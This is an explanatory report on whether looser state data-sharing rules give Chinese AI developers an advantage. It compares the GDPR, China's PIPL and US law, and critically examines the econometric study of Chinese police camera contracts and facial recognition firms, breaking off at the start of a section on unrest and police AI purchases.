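# Government data sharing and AI development in China, the United States and Europe

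## The claimed Chinese data advantage and the laws behind it

In artificial intelligence (AI), government data sharing means public bodies supplying records to the organisations that build AI systems. Developers need examples to train their systems, and police forces, hospitals, courts and tax offices hold many that are not on the open internet. Governments differ in how much of this material they let developers have. In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs most uses of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. China has had a comparable statute, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), since November 2021. The United States has no general federal privacy statute and relies on the Constitution, industry-specific laws and state laws.

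Many people infer from these differences that China trains better AI. The inference depends on three claims: looser rules give Chinese developers more data from the state, the extra data improve their models, and the goal of social stability justifies the rules. Chinese officials call the prevention and suppression of protest and unrest "stability maintenance" (*weiwen*). Each claim can be false even if the others are true. For example, a police force may film a whole city for political reasons and give none of the footage to developers, or a developer may receive the footage and gain little because its product learns from text.

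A popular version of the claim appears in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*. According to the article, more than half of the world's roughly one billion surveillance cameras are in China. Police footage obtained through contracts is its explanation for Chinese firms' lead in facial recognition, software that matches an image of a face to other images or to an identity. The Harvard economist David Yang argues in the article that privacy rules can hurt industries that depend on data, but adds that this alone does not settle whether the rules are justified. All of the article's evidence concerns facial recognition, though its warning to Western policymakers covers young AI companies in general.

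### Surveillance data as a subsidy

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) makes the argument more carefully. Its framework has three actors: an authoritarian regime, the public and high-tech firms. The regime stays in power through repression, censorship, surveillance and public spending. Surveillance also produces data, which the regime can pass to domestic firms as what the paper calls an "input-subsidy", giving them free or cheaply what they would otherwise have to buy or gather. Better AI then makes surveillance and censorship more effective, and these yield more data.

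They argue that the institutions behind this gain also damage research. Censorship works like a tax on information. In 2013, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for unlimited access to the World Wide Web. The harm from surveillance is less obvious. In psychological experiments, people who believed they were being watched in order to be judged or controlled lost some of their interest in the task itself, and Karpa and colleagues consider that interest a main source of creative work. Chinese academics teach in front of classroom cameras, and their students can report them through an app.

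China then gains overall if progress comes from feeding larger datasets to known methods, while freer societies gain if it needs new ideas. The paper's tables list 13 Chinese institutions among the 20 with the most AI publications in 2015–2019, but only one, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among the top 20 in an index of selected leading journals. That pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit a research system that had grown very fast without censorship.

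Karpa and colleagues offer a hypothesis and a research agenda, and they acknowledge that empirical work is scarce. Their evidence for the benefits comes mainly from one econometric study of Chinese police contracts and facial recognition software, and they say most of the gains so far have been in surveillance technology. They describe the data open to Chinese researchers in autonomous driving, speech recognition and robotics as mixed at best, and often worse than in the United States or Europe. Local officials have no incentive to release data and fear getting into trouble if they do. This complicates the simple version of the claim, because the political system that gathers the data also gives its officials reasons to withhold them.

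### What training data are and how they travel

Training data are the examples from which a model learns its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. To train a facial recognition model, a developer typically collects several pictures of each of many people and labels them by person. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers. If two pictures of the same person produce very different lists, or pictures of different people produce similar lists, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. The trained model runs without the pictures because what it learned from them is stored in the parameters.

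More pictures help train a face recognition model if they add variety, such as bad light, odd angles or faces unlike those already in the set. Street footage has plenty of bad light and odd angles, but it isn't labeled with names. Someone has to match the frames to identities, for example through police identity photographs, before they can be used to train a model to recognize individuals. Names aren't needed for counting pedestrians or following a car. A language model learns to predict the next word in a body of text, so street footage is almost useless for training one.

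Discussions of China's data tend to conflate four kinds of data transfer, but the claim of a Chinese data advantage depends on only one of them.

Chinese government departments share data with each other. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), an analysis by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, describes 2016 State Council measures under which departments classify their information as shareable without conditions, shareable with restrictions, or not shareable. This sharing makes the state better informed but does not give developers any data.

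Government bodies also supply data to firms, and the alleged advantage would have to come from this sharing. Examples in Karpa and colleagues include Alibaba's Zhima credit score, which drew on government records as well as payment data, and the makers of smart glasses for the police, who used shared data to improve their systems. How much a firm gains depends heavily on the terms of sharing. A firm that works on footage inside a police server room, and leaves with neither the footage nor a model trained on it, can carry little over to its next product.

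Data also move from firms to the government. Chinese payment, shopping and messaging companies hold a great deal of data about their customers, and the authorities can obtain much of it. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes Chinese data laws as restricting private companies while reserving broad control for the state. Handing over records gives a company no new training data, because it already had those records.

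Finally, developers copy text and images from the open web without going through a public body. Language models were developed using this material. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judges that leading developers have largely exhausted it and that public text now gives little competitive advantage. According to the Commission, the data that remains scarce is held inside firms and institutions.

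### The European starting point

The GDPR requires an organisation to have one of six legal bases for processing personal data: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest. A legitimate interest allows processing without consent, provided that the person's rights do not outweigh it. Private developers rely on this basis to train on data from people whom they could not ask individually, and its scope is a central dispute in the reform of the GDPR. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest as a basis for their official tasks.

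An organisation needs more than a legal basis to use data that came from elsewhere. Purpose limitation generally bars it from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on the connection between the two purposes, the setting in which the data were collected, their sensitivity, the likely consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The rules are more lenient for scientific research.

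The GDPR also bans processing certain sensitive data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. The ban covers biometric data when an organisation uses them to identify someone. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary photograph of a crowd until software starts to extract faces from it for identification. The exceptions include explicit consent and processing permitted by a law that serves a substantial public interest.

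Police forces in the EU mostly process data under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead of the GDPR. The directive applies when they process data to prevent or investigate crime, and each member state has written it into national law in its own way.

### The Chinese starting point

The PIPL looks familiar to a European lawyer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* points out that it requires a lawful ground even for collection, separates the organisation that decides on the processing from the contractor that carries it out, and covers the public sector as well as the private. Article 13, in the translation published as DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), accepts the following grounds:

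- consent;
- a contract with the person, or personnel management;
- statutory duties;
- public health emergencies and urgent threats to life, health or property;
- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest;
- reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public;
- other circumstances that laws or administrative regulations provide for.

China's Personal Information Protection Law does not recognise legitimate interest as a ground for using personal information. Under the GDPR, a European company can train a model on its customers' records if its interest outweighs theirs. A Chinese company whose plan fits none of the other grounds needs the customers' consent. It needs separate consent, given for that specific act, to make personal information public or to pass it to another organisation that will decide for itself how to use it. Using sensitive information, which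 includes biometrics, health, finances and location, also requires separate consent. In grave cases a fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover under the GDPR.

The PIPL is more permissive than the GDPR about personal information published on the web. Article 27 of the PIPL lets organisations use lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope unless the person clearly refuses, but they need consent if the use would have a major effect on that person's rights and interests. The GDPR has no equivalent general ground for using public data.

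The PIPL restricts state bodies much less than companies. It formally applies to them, and Article 34 limits their processing to what their statutory duties require. But they don't need consent to process information for those duties, and Article 35 exempts them from notifying people where notice would impede their work. A state body that breaks the law faces an order to correct its conduct, from its superiors or the responsible regulator, and discipline for the officials involved, rather than the fines above that companies face. Writing about a draft of the law in January 2021, Horsley called its application to state bodies "largely aspirational" and noted that Chinese courts are reluctant to take up national security matters. That draft also had an article forbidding state bodies to give personal information to others, including other state bodies, without consent or legal authority. The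 enacted chapter on state bodies has no such article, so the law's general rules on sharing information apply instead.

*China's emerging data protection framework* (Creemers, 2022) concludes that the PIPL mainly regulates the relationship between large technology companies and consumers, and does not meaningfully constrain what the state collects and uses. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) goes further, arguing that the party-state adopted privacy law to preserve its surveillance. In this account, the central leadership softens criticism of its own intrusions by presenting itself as the guardian of citizens against criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments. Jia also reports that Communist Party organs now describe invasions of privacy as a source of social instability. This matters for the claimed data advantage because a government that worries about unrest has reason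 both to install cameras and to stop contractors from using the footage however they like.

Much of the writing on China's advantage took shape before these rules. Karpa and colleagues dated their paper 2 November 2021, one day after the PIPL took effect. They cite two works, from 2011 and 2014, for their statement that Chinese privacy regulation is much weaker than European or American regulation. Jia notes that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 already required network operators to obtain consent before collecting personal information. Still, a finding about police contracts from those years reflects an older legal order and does not show what the law permits now.

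### The American starting point

In the United States, legal protection for data depends on who holds it and where. The Fourth Amendment restrains searches by the government, not by private companies. Courts have traditionally given little protection to what people expose to view on a public street, although the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location records over a long period. Separate federal statutes cover medical, educational, financial and driver records. According to CIGI's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to justify their systems of records, limits how they use the data and gives people access to their own files. The Act covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to city police departments.

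State law fills some of the gaps. California gives consumers rights against businesses. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's face geometry, and lets individuals sue. Many states have no comparable rule on biometrics.

### One request under three systems

Suppose a city's police film the main streets, and a company asks for a copy of the footage to train a facial recognition model. The company hopes to sell the model to the police and later to shops.

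In the EU, the police hold the footage under national rules that implement the Law Enforcement Directive. Giving it to the company for its own product changes the purpose, which the directive allows only where EU or national law authorises it. The GDPR then governs what the company does with the footage. The company might claim a legitimate interest, but that does not lift the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data to identify people, and the company cannot practically get explicit consent from every passer-by. It could look for an exception in national law, or it could train a model purely on behalf of the police, who would remain responsible for the data and would have to show that the biometric processing was strictly necessary. An independent data protection authority could examine either arrangement.

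An American city may be able to grant the request far more easily. No general federal statute forbids the police to hand over a copy of the footage, and a public-records law may even require them to release some of it to anyone who asks. If the state has no biometric statute and the city council has passed no rules on surveillance technology, department policy and the contract determine what the company may do. In Illinois, the company would need written consent from everyone whose face geometry it extracted for its own product, though the statute exempts contractors while they work for a local government. For this request, at least, the United States may well have the loosest written rules of the three.

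Article 26 of China's PIPL allows images and identifying information from cameras and other equipment in public places to be used only to safeguard public security, unless each person separately consents to another use. A model for shops does not meet this requirement, but one for the police plausibly could. The police could then entrust the work to the company under Article 21, which limits the contractor to the agreed purpose and requires it to return or delete the personal information when the contract ends.

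The State Council, China's cabinet, tightened these terms in the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), in force since April 2025. Article 19 forbids contractors from using footage for anything unrelated to the work they were hired to do, and from keeping, processing or passing it on without authorisation. Article 17 requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete any that has served its purpose, unless another law sets a different period. A company could therefore obtain years of old recordings only if there was still a reason to keep them.

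China's facial recognition measures, which took effect in June 2025, do not apply to research and development or algorithm training. The exemption lifts only the requirements of the measures themselves, including their filing and storage duties, and leaves the PIPL and the camera regulations in place. CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the exemption a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use" of the technology for those purposes. That description is too broad if it means all Chinese law.

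The larger gap is that the PIPL and the camera regulations cover the footage and the personal information in it, but neither mentions the model parameters a contractor has learned from them. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a company could delete all the footage when its police contract ends and still own the facial recognition system it improved with that footage. American regulators have addressed this at least once. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. In China, Article 24 of the camera regulations makes the police responsible for supervising how anyone uses the camera system, and the police are also the ones handing over the footage.

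## Chinese police camera contracts and facial recognition software

Police contracts are the best-documented way in which Chinese developers have gained access to state data. On 29 August 2018, for instance, a municipal police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang hired an AI company to expand its system for collecting identity information. The company had to provide facial recognition software that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) gives this contract as an example. The econometric study, on which both Harvard Magazine and Karpa and colleagues rely, examines whether access to police data leads firms to produce more software for commercial customers.

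### From police footage to shop software

A company that builds such a system works with police data, including video from street cameras and possibly photographs labelled with people's names. According to Beraja and colleagues, the company can train an algorithm to follow a face from camera to camera, or to match a face in the video to a database of known people. It can then use the footage, or an algorithm already trained on it, to build a product for shops that want to track or recognise their customers. Yang told Harvard Magazine that retailers want to distinguish first-time visitors from repeat customers, and that the police want something very similar.

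In 2019, the founder of a leading Chinese AI company described government data as the biggest source of data for firms of its kind. The Heilongjiang contract is weaker evidence of the value of access to this data, because 30 million is the number of images the system had to be able to handle. The terms that Beraja and colleagues report do not specify whether the company could copy the images or train its own models on them.

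### The camera programmes behind the contracts

China's public cameras come from several overlapping programmes. Peterson's *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (2020) and ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describe the main ones.

| Programme | Start | Lead bodies | Purpose and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield | Early 2000s | Ministry of Public Security | Population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, later cameras |
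| Safe Cities | 2003 | Ministries of Public Security and of Science and Technology | Disaster warnings, traffic management and policing; 22 provinces and 21 cities by 2005 |
| Skynet | 2005 | Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | Cameras on main streets and around schools and business districts; a reported 20 million by 2018 |
| Smart Cities | 2012 | Ministry of Public Security | Networked sensors and cameras for traffic and policing |
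| Sharp Eyes | 2015 | Nine state and Communist Party bodies | Rural cameras, and full coverage of public spaces by 2020 |

Officials justified Sharp Eyes partly as a way to maintain stability. In government documents quoted by ChinaFile, they warned that people with different grievances could cross jurisdictions, band together and "assemble illegally", which made protests and riots, officially called "mass incidents", hard to predict. According to ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance*, the central government gave Sharp Eyes projects 3.1 billion yuan between 2015 and the end of 2017.

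Local police buy most of the equipment. ChinaFile analysed about 22,000 notices of awarded surveillance contracts from 2004 to 2020, and about 65 percent of the purchasers had "public security" in their names. Another 7 percent were Political and Legal Affairs Commissions, the party bodies that supervise the police. A company that wanted street footage therefore usually had to deal with a local police department, and there was no single national archive.

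The cameras were also less capable than Chinese state media suggested. State media claimed Skynet could scan the country's whole population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. A vice president of Megvii, a leading Chinese facial recognition company, said the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. Peterson adds that different systems stored their video separately and that there is no reliable count of cameras with facial recognition. Slow scanning is a bigger problem for the police than for a developer, who can train on stored video at any speed. Poor images are a problem for both, and Peterson expects them wherever police add facial recognition to old cameras.

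### A model of government data in commercial software

Beraja and colleagues begin with a simple model of a firm that has won a government contract and makes software for both the state and private customers. Its output of commercial software, $q_c$, and of government software, $q_g$, depends on the following inputs:

$$q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)$$

$$q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)$$

$d_g$ is government data and $d_p$ is private data. $s$ covers other inputs that serve both kinds of software, such as programs for managing large datasets. $n_c$ and $n_g$ cover inputs that serve only one kind at a time, such as an engineer's working hours. $X$ describes the firm, and $C$ covers everything about the contract, including any political connections it brings, except the amount of data.

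The model's main assumption is that the same government data enter both equations. Footage used for a police product is still there when the firm starts on a retail product, whereas an engineer who spends a month on the police product has lost that month. If two identical firms win contracts that differ only in the amount of data, the difference in their commercial output is:

$$\frac{\Delta q_c}{\Delta d_g} = \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial d_p}\frac{\Delta d_p}{\Delta d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial s}\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial n_c}\frac{\Delta n_c}{\Delta d_g}$$

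The first term is the direct gain from the data, and the rest are indirect effects. A firm with police footage may gather less private data, which reduces the gain. It may also get better at handling large datasets, which increases it. The police work may also take engineers away from commercial products, an effect economists call crowding out. If it diverts enough engineers, a contract with more data could lower commercial output.

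In the study's model, police footage can raise a firm's commercial output even if law or technology keeps the footage with the police, as long as the firm can reuse the algorithm it trained on that footage. The study treats this case as indistinguishable from one in which the firm reuses the footage itself. The difference matters legally because China's current rules cover the footage but not the trained algorithm.

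### Firms, contracts and cameras

To test the model, Beraja and colleagues used company databases to identify 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, close to all that were active. They also collected 2,997,105 contracts, issued by all levels of government between 2013 and 2019, from the finance ministry's procurement database. Public security agencies issued 410,510 of these contracts, of which 28,023 involved at least one facial recognition firm. The study counts police departments, border control, stability maintenance offices and the units that run "smart city" systems as public security agencies.

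Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so researchers can use the registrations to count products. To check their data, the researchers looked up the 103 software releases Megvii had listed in the prospectus for its planned stock market flotation and found all of them. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a program to sort the rest by intended customer. "Visual recognition system for smart retail" counts as commercial, for instance, and a monitoring system for main traffic routes counts as government software. Products with no clear customer go into a general category.

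No database records how much footage a firm received, so the study uses cameras as a stand-in. It uses 5,837 purchase contracts to count the high-resolution cameras that government units in each prefecture (the level of government below the province) had bought by a given date, then divides the count by the prefecture's population. The study calls a police contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median on this measure when it awarded the contract, and data-scarce if it was below. The researchers chose cameras per person because a dense network is more likely to film the same face several times, and repeated views of one face make better training data.

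The main regression follows each firm in six-month periods before and after its first police contract:

$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T} T_{it} Data_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T} T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The outcome $y_{it}$ is the total number of commercial products that firm $i$ had released by period $t$. The variable $T_{it}$ counts periods relative to the firm's first contract, and $Data_i$ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. The coefficients $\beta_{2T}$ measure the output over time of firms with data-scarce contracts, and $\beta_{1T}$ measure the additional output of firms with data-rich ones. The term $\gamma_i$ controls for permanent differences between firms, $\alpha_t$ controls for anything that affected the whole industry in a given period, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error.

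Beraja and colleagues use what they call a triple-differences design, which compares output before and after a contract, between firms that won contracts at different times, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. The last comparison is the most important to their argument because any police contract may bring money and prestige, so a comparison with firms that had no contract could not isolate the effect of the data. Of the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 had a data-rich contract and 532 a data-scarce one.

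### Results after three years

Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products and about 2.9 more government products than firms with data-scarce contracts. Beraja and colleagues put these increases at 20.2 percent and 51.9 percent. The second percentage looks high. According to their summary table, police contractors had an average of 7.8 government products before the first contract, so 2.9 more would be an increase of about 37 percent.

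The regression coefficients also give totals for each type of firm, measured from the half-year before the contract:

| New products after three years | Data-scarce contract | Extra for data-rich | Data-rich contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Government | 5.6 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Both | 11.4 | 4.8 | 16.2 |

Commercial output grew alongside government output, so any crowding out was smaller than the gains. Data-rich firms gained 7.7 commercial products and data-scarce firms gained 5.8, so the regression can attribute only the difference of 1.9 to richer data. The growth that both groups shared may come partly from data, because prefectures below the median still have cameras. It may also come partly from the money and experience that any police contract brings, and partly from firms that were about to expand anyway.

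That estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 0.55 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The gap was about 1.0 after one year and fell to 0.5 after 18 months, when it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It then rose to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9 over the next three half-years. The evidence for a commercial effect therefore comes mainly from the third year.

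### Rival explanations

Firms that won data-rich contracts were stronger from the start. On average they were two and a half years older than firms with data-scarce contracts and had already released 27.4 products, compared with 21.2. The regression removes any permanent advantage, but not one that was growing. Beraja and colleagues therefore checked whether the data-rich firms were already pulling ahead before their contracts, and found no sign of it. If anything, the estimates suggest that these firms lost a little ground in the preceding year and a half, though the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The main result also barely changed when the researchers allowed growth rates to vary with firms' age, capital, earlier funding rounds and earlier software.

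These checks may miss one form of selection. Discussing the 2021 draft in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) asked what would happen if police forces with many cameras picked firms with better growth potential. An experienced buyer might recognise such a firm before its potential shows up in its age, funding or product count. The published study does not directly measure what the buyers knew.

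As another check against selection, the researchers counted every police contract as data-rich and contracts with other bodies, such as banks and schools, as data-scarce. The results were similar. The researchers argue that selection is unlikely to explain both comparisons because it often runs in opposite directions. For example, they say that police contractors had more capital than other contractors, but that firms hired in heavily filmed prefectures had less than firms hired elsewhere. The second claim contradicts the study's own summary table, where firms in heavily filmed prefectures have an average capital of 35.3 million US dollars, against 19.9 million for the others. On those figures, the firms with more capital are on the data-rich side in both comparisons, so this check does little to rule out selection.

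A data-rich contract might also help a firm by paying more, involving different tasks, or giving it a foothold in a richer city with more customers. The estimates stayed much the same when the researchers controlled for the contract's value, the prefecture's income per person and the wording of the tasks.

Reputation is harder to measure. A contract with a well-equipped police force may impress investors and customers regardless of the footage it provides. Beraja and colleagues looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers already knew something about the quality of these companies, so a further contract should have added less to their reputation. Data-rich contracts still had a larger effect than data-scarce ones.

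The result held in two tests of whether political ties explained it. One left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, where connections may be worth most, and the other left out contracts between firms and their home-province governments. Firms may have useful connections outside their home provinces, but these would explain the gap only if they were more common among data-rich contracts.

The researchers then tried to separate the direct effect of the data from the effect of what firms learn by handling so much of it. After data-rich contracts, firms also produced more software for storing, sending and managing data, so they did learn something. But controlling for how much of this software a firm had made before its contract hardly changed the main estimate. The researchers conclude that the data or the trained algorithms had an important direct effect. That conclusion depends on a firm's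 earlier data software being a good guide to how much it could learn from a police contract.

More firms bid for data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices. Beraja and colleagues treat this as a sign of selection, since a valuable contract attracts stronger firms. It is also some indirect evidence that firms valued the footage, since firms that did would accept less money to get it.

### Access, product counts and accuracy

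The study's biggest weakness is that it never observes firms receiving the data. It infers access from the number of cameras nearby, but a police force with thousands of cameras could still keep its contractor away from the recordings. Bombardini also questioned the use of cameras per person. In her hypothetical example, Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, while Daqing, in the same province, has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras. The measure ranks Daqing as richer in data, although Harbin has more cameras and more people to film. The published version repeats the analysis with the total number of cameras and gets similar results, which answers this objection but still doesn't show whether firms had access to the data.

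The measure of output is also limited, because a registered product may be excellent or mediocre and the study does not measure how accurately any of them recognise faces. The study does show that firms with more software have higher market values, and that data-rich contracts also raise the output of video facial recognition software, which needs especially large amounts of data. Both findings suggest that the extra products had some value, but neither shows that they made fewer mistakes.

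Chinese companies dominated the rankings in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of face recognition accuracy, according to Harvard Magazine. Matching those results to the contracts could show whether firms' software became more accurate after they gained access to more cameras. The rankings alone cannot show this, nor can the contract study's finding that some firms released more products.

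Sorting products by customer adds some uncertainty. In tests, the program had a median accuracy of 72 percent for the type of customer and 98 percent for the product's function. Police contracts also raise government output, so government products misclassified as commercial would look like a spillover. If one in ten of the extra government products ended up in the commercial group, they would account for about 0.3 of the 1.9 extra commercial products. The researchers report that the program is very accurate on government software and tends to put doubtful commercial products in the general category. Stricter cut-offs did not change the result, so misclassification probably explains only a small part of it.

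The study compares Chinese firms only with one another, so it cannot show that they outperform American or European firms. Some of those firms had other sources of face images, such as the web photographs that the American company Clearview AI collected. Harvard Magazine's statement that facial recognition firms "languished" in the West goes beyond this evidence. But Beraja and colleagues say that government data contributed to the rise of Chinese facial recognition firms, and leave open whether surveillance states have a comparative advantage in AI.

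### The 2025 facial recognition rules

Bombardini also asked whether the Chinese government restricted what firms could do with data from their contracts. For most of the period in the study, no national regulation dealt specifically with public video. Sixth Tone's *China Cracks Down on Peeping Toms* reports that a first draft appeared in November 2016 and then stalled for years, while a few local governments wrote their own rules. The State Council's camera regulations came only in 2025. Before then, general laws and the contracts themselves could still limit how firms used the data, but the study does not examine those limits.

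China's facial recognition measures followed two months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security. In CSET's translation, an organisation that uses the technology needs a specific purpose and must show "sufficient necessity". It must tell people who is processing their faces, why and for how long. If it relies on consent, people must be able to withdraw it. The organisation must also assess the effects on people beforehand and keep the assessment report for at least three years.

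Under the measures, a business cannot make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work. It must normally keep facial data on the device that recorded them and not send them over the internet. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the regulator at provincial level or above within 30 working days. The measures also encourage organisations to verify identities through national databases so that they collect fewer faces themselves. If companies follow that advice, police footage could become more valuable to developers.

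The measures have no general exemption for the police. They apply to any organisation that decides for itself why and how to process facial data, which appears to include police departments. But The Edge Malaysia (2025) noted that they do not mention security authorities' use of facial recognition. Many of the duties also have exceptions that police can use. The consent rules apply only to organisations that rely on consent, and police can rely on their statutory duties instead. Other laws or administrative regulations can remove the duty to notify people and the ban on sending facial data over the internet.

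Equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. This is an obstacle for a shopping centre that wants to profile its visitors, but the police say they already do this. The Ministry of Public Security helped write the measures, and police authorities help enforce them. Under both the camera regulations and the PIPL, misuse by officers is mainly handled through internal discipline.

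The most important provision for developers is still the exemption for research and algorithm training. The regulator intended this exemption. Its guidance on the measures, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, describes them as regulating facial data while allowing space for research and development. Anyone who later identifies shoppers with a model trained under the exemption must follow the measures in full. China has therefore tightened the rules on commercial use of facial recognition more than those on its development.

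### Government data as infrastructure

Drawing on the contract study, Yang told Harvard Magazine that Western governments could treat access to government data as key public infrastructure, like roads or bridges, without giving up basic privacy protections and civil liberties. He argues that people in the Western debate consider the harm to privacy from sharing data but ignore the economic cost of withholding it.

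The comparison between government data and roads works well for data that contain no people. Many firms can use the same satellite map without using it up, and Beraja and colleagues cite research that found public satellite maps had increased gold discoveries and helped new companies enter mining. Under Chinese police contracts, however, only the winning firm gets access to the footage. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms could distort competition and discourage new ones. To treat data like roads, a government would have to give every qualified developer access on the same terms, which China's police do not do.

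The people in footage bear the risks when it is shared, and most of them never had a chance to refuse. This objection does not apply to roads. Bombardini called the harm to personal freedom and privacy the "elephant in the (Zoom) room". Peterson's account of Xinjiang shows how severe that harm can be. The authorities in this north-western Chinese region have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. A police platform there uses data from facial recognition cameras and phone, vehicle and identity records. It flags people for lawful behaviour such as using WhatsApp or "too much" electricity, and officers then interrogate them. Peterson links this surveillance to the internment of between one and three million people.

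Yang could fairly reply that he is proposing access with safeguards, and that a Western city could share footage without building anything like the Xinjiang platform. This is realistic for some products, such as those that count pedestrians or manage traffic, because developers can still use video in which the faces are blurred. Facial recognition is harder because blurring removes what the model has to learn, while leaving faces visible exposes the people filmed. The proposal is therefore easiest to defend for products other than the one Yang and his colleagues studied. For facial recognition, they estimate the benefit at about two extra commercial products per firm over three years. They did not estimate the value of those products to the public or the harm to the people recorded.

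## Police purchasing of AI after local unrest in China

Chinese police departments answer to local leaders whose careers can suffer if a protest breaks out. Stability maintenance therefore gives officials a motive to buy surveillance technology and a justification for collecting the data it runs on. A second study, by Andrew Kao and the economists who did the police contract research, traces the links from unrest to police purchases, and from those purchases to the software that contractors later release.

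### Stability as a duty of local officials

In April 2015, the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on building a system to prevent crime and disorder (*中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅印发《关于加强社会治安防控体系建设的意见》*). It makes the leading party and government officials in each place the "first responsible persons" for public order and counts the results in their performance assessments. If neglect leads to rampant crime, serious disorder or a major incident, a "one-vote veto" applies, under which this failure can cancel out good results on other measures.

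Under rules issued in 2016, leaders face punishment if several "mass incidents", a term that covers protests, occur within a short time, or if one is particularly grave, according to Xinhua's *Party, government leaders to be punished for inaction in maintaining public security* (2016). Penalties range from a circulated reprimand to dismissal, and some cases can lead to prosecution. Zou and Chen (2016) reported in Chinese for Xinhua that these were the first such penalties in the Party's internal regulations.

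Local law now contains similar duties. Under the Chongqing Municipal People's Congress' *重庆市平安建设条例* (2025), a regulation on public safety and stability in force since January 2026, officials can be punished if they fail to take the required measures and a major mass incident follows. They can also be punished for reporting an incident late or hiding it. Officials in Chongqing therefore have reason to prevent protests and to be able to show superiors afterwards that they took precautions.

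The same texts present data as a way to meet the duty. The 2015 opinion tells departments to connect their systems and share information, and calls for denser, networked cameras and a national population database built on identity numbers. It also promotes "grid management", in which local staff keep track of the people, places, incidents and organisations in a small area. All these measures are subject to information security and citizens' lawful rights. In a speech that September, the Party's security chief Meng Jianzhu urged officials to replace crude day-to-day management with a "data culture" (Meng (2018), in *深入推进社会治理创新 切实提高维护公共安全能力水平*). The State Council's AI plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), says AI has "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability", partly because, according to the plan, it can detect changes in the psychology of groups.

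Chongqing's regulation requires agencies including the police, internet regulators, market regulators and the offices that receive citizens' petitions to pool data so that the city can predict risks. Neither the regulation nor the 2015 opinion provides for giving the pooled data to AI developers.

The police can also use footage from cameras they did not buy. *China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the 2025 camera regulations in full. Under these regulations, local governments pay for cameras on main roads and squares from their own budgets. Shopping centres, schools, hospitals and stations must install their own in areas that matter for public security. State bodies may retrieve footage from any of these systems when they need it for law enforcement or emergencies.

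Officials justify the cameras and databases mainly by citing terrorism, violent crime, accidents and fraud. But the 2015 opinion also lists preventing "major mass incidents" among its aims, so preventing protest is declared policy. Researchers still have to infer whether a particular police department bought a particular system because of protest rather than burglary or traffic.

### From unrest to purchases

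Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested this by comparing the timing of unrest and purchases. They took their record of unrest from the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It gave them 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to the same finance ministry procurement records they had used in the contract study, and estimated the following equation for each prefecture $i$ and quarter $t$:

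$$AI_{i,t+1} = \beta\, Unrest_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

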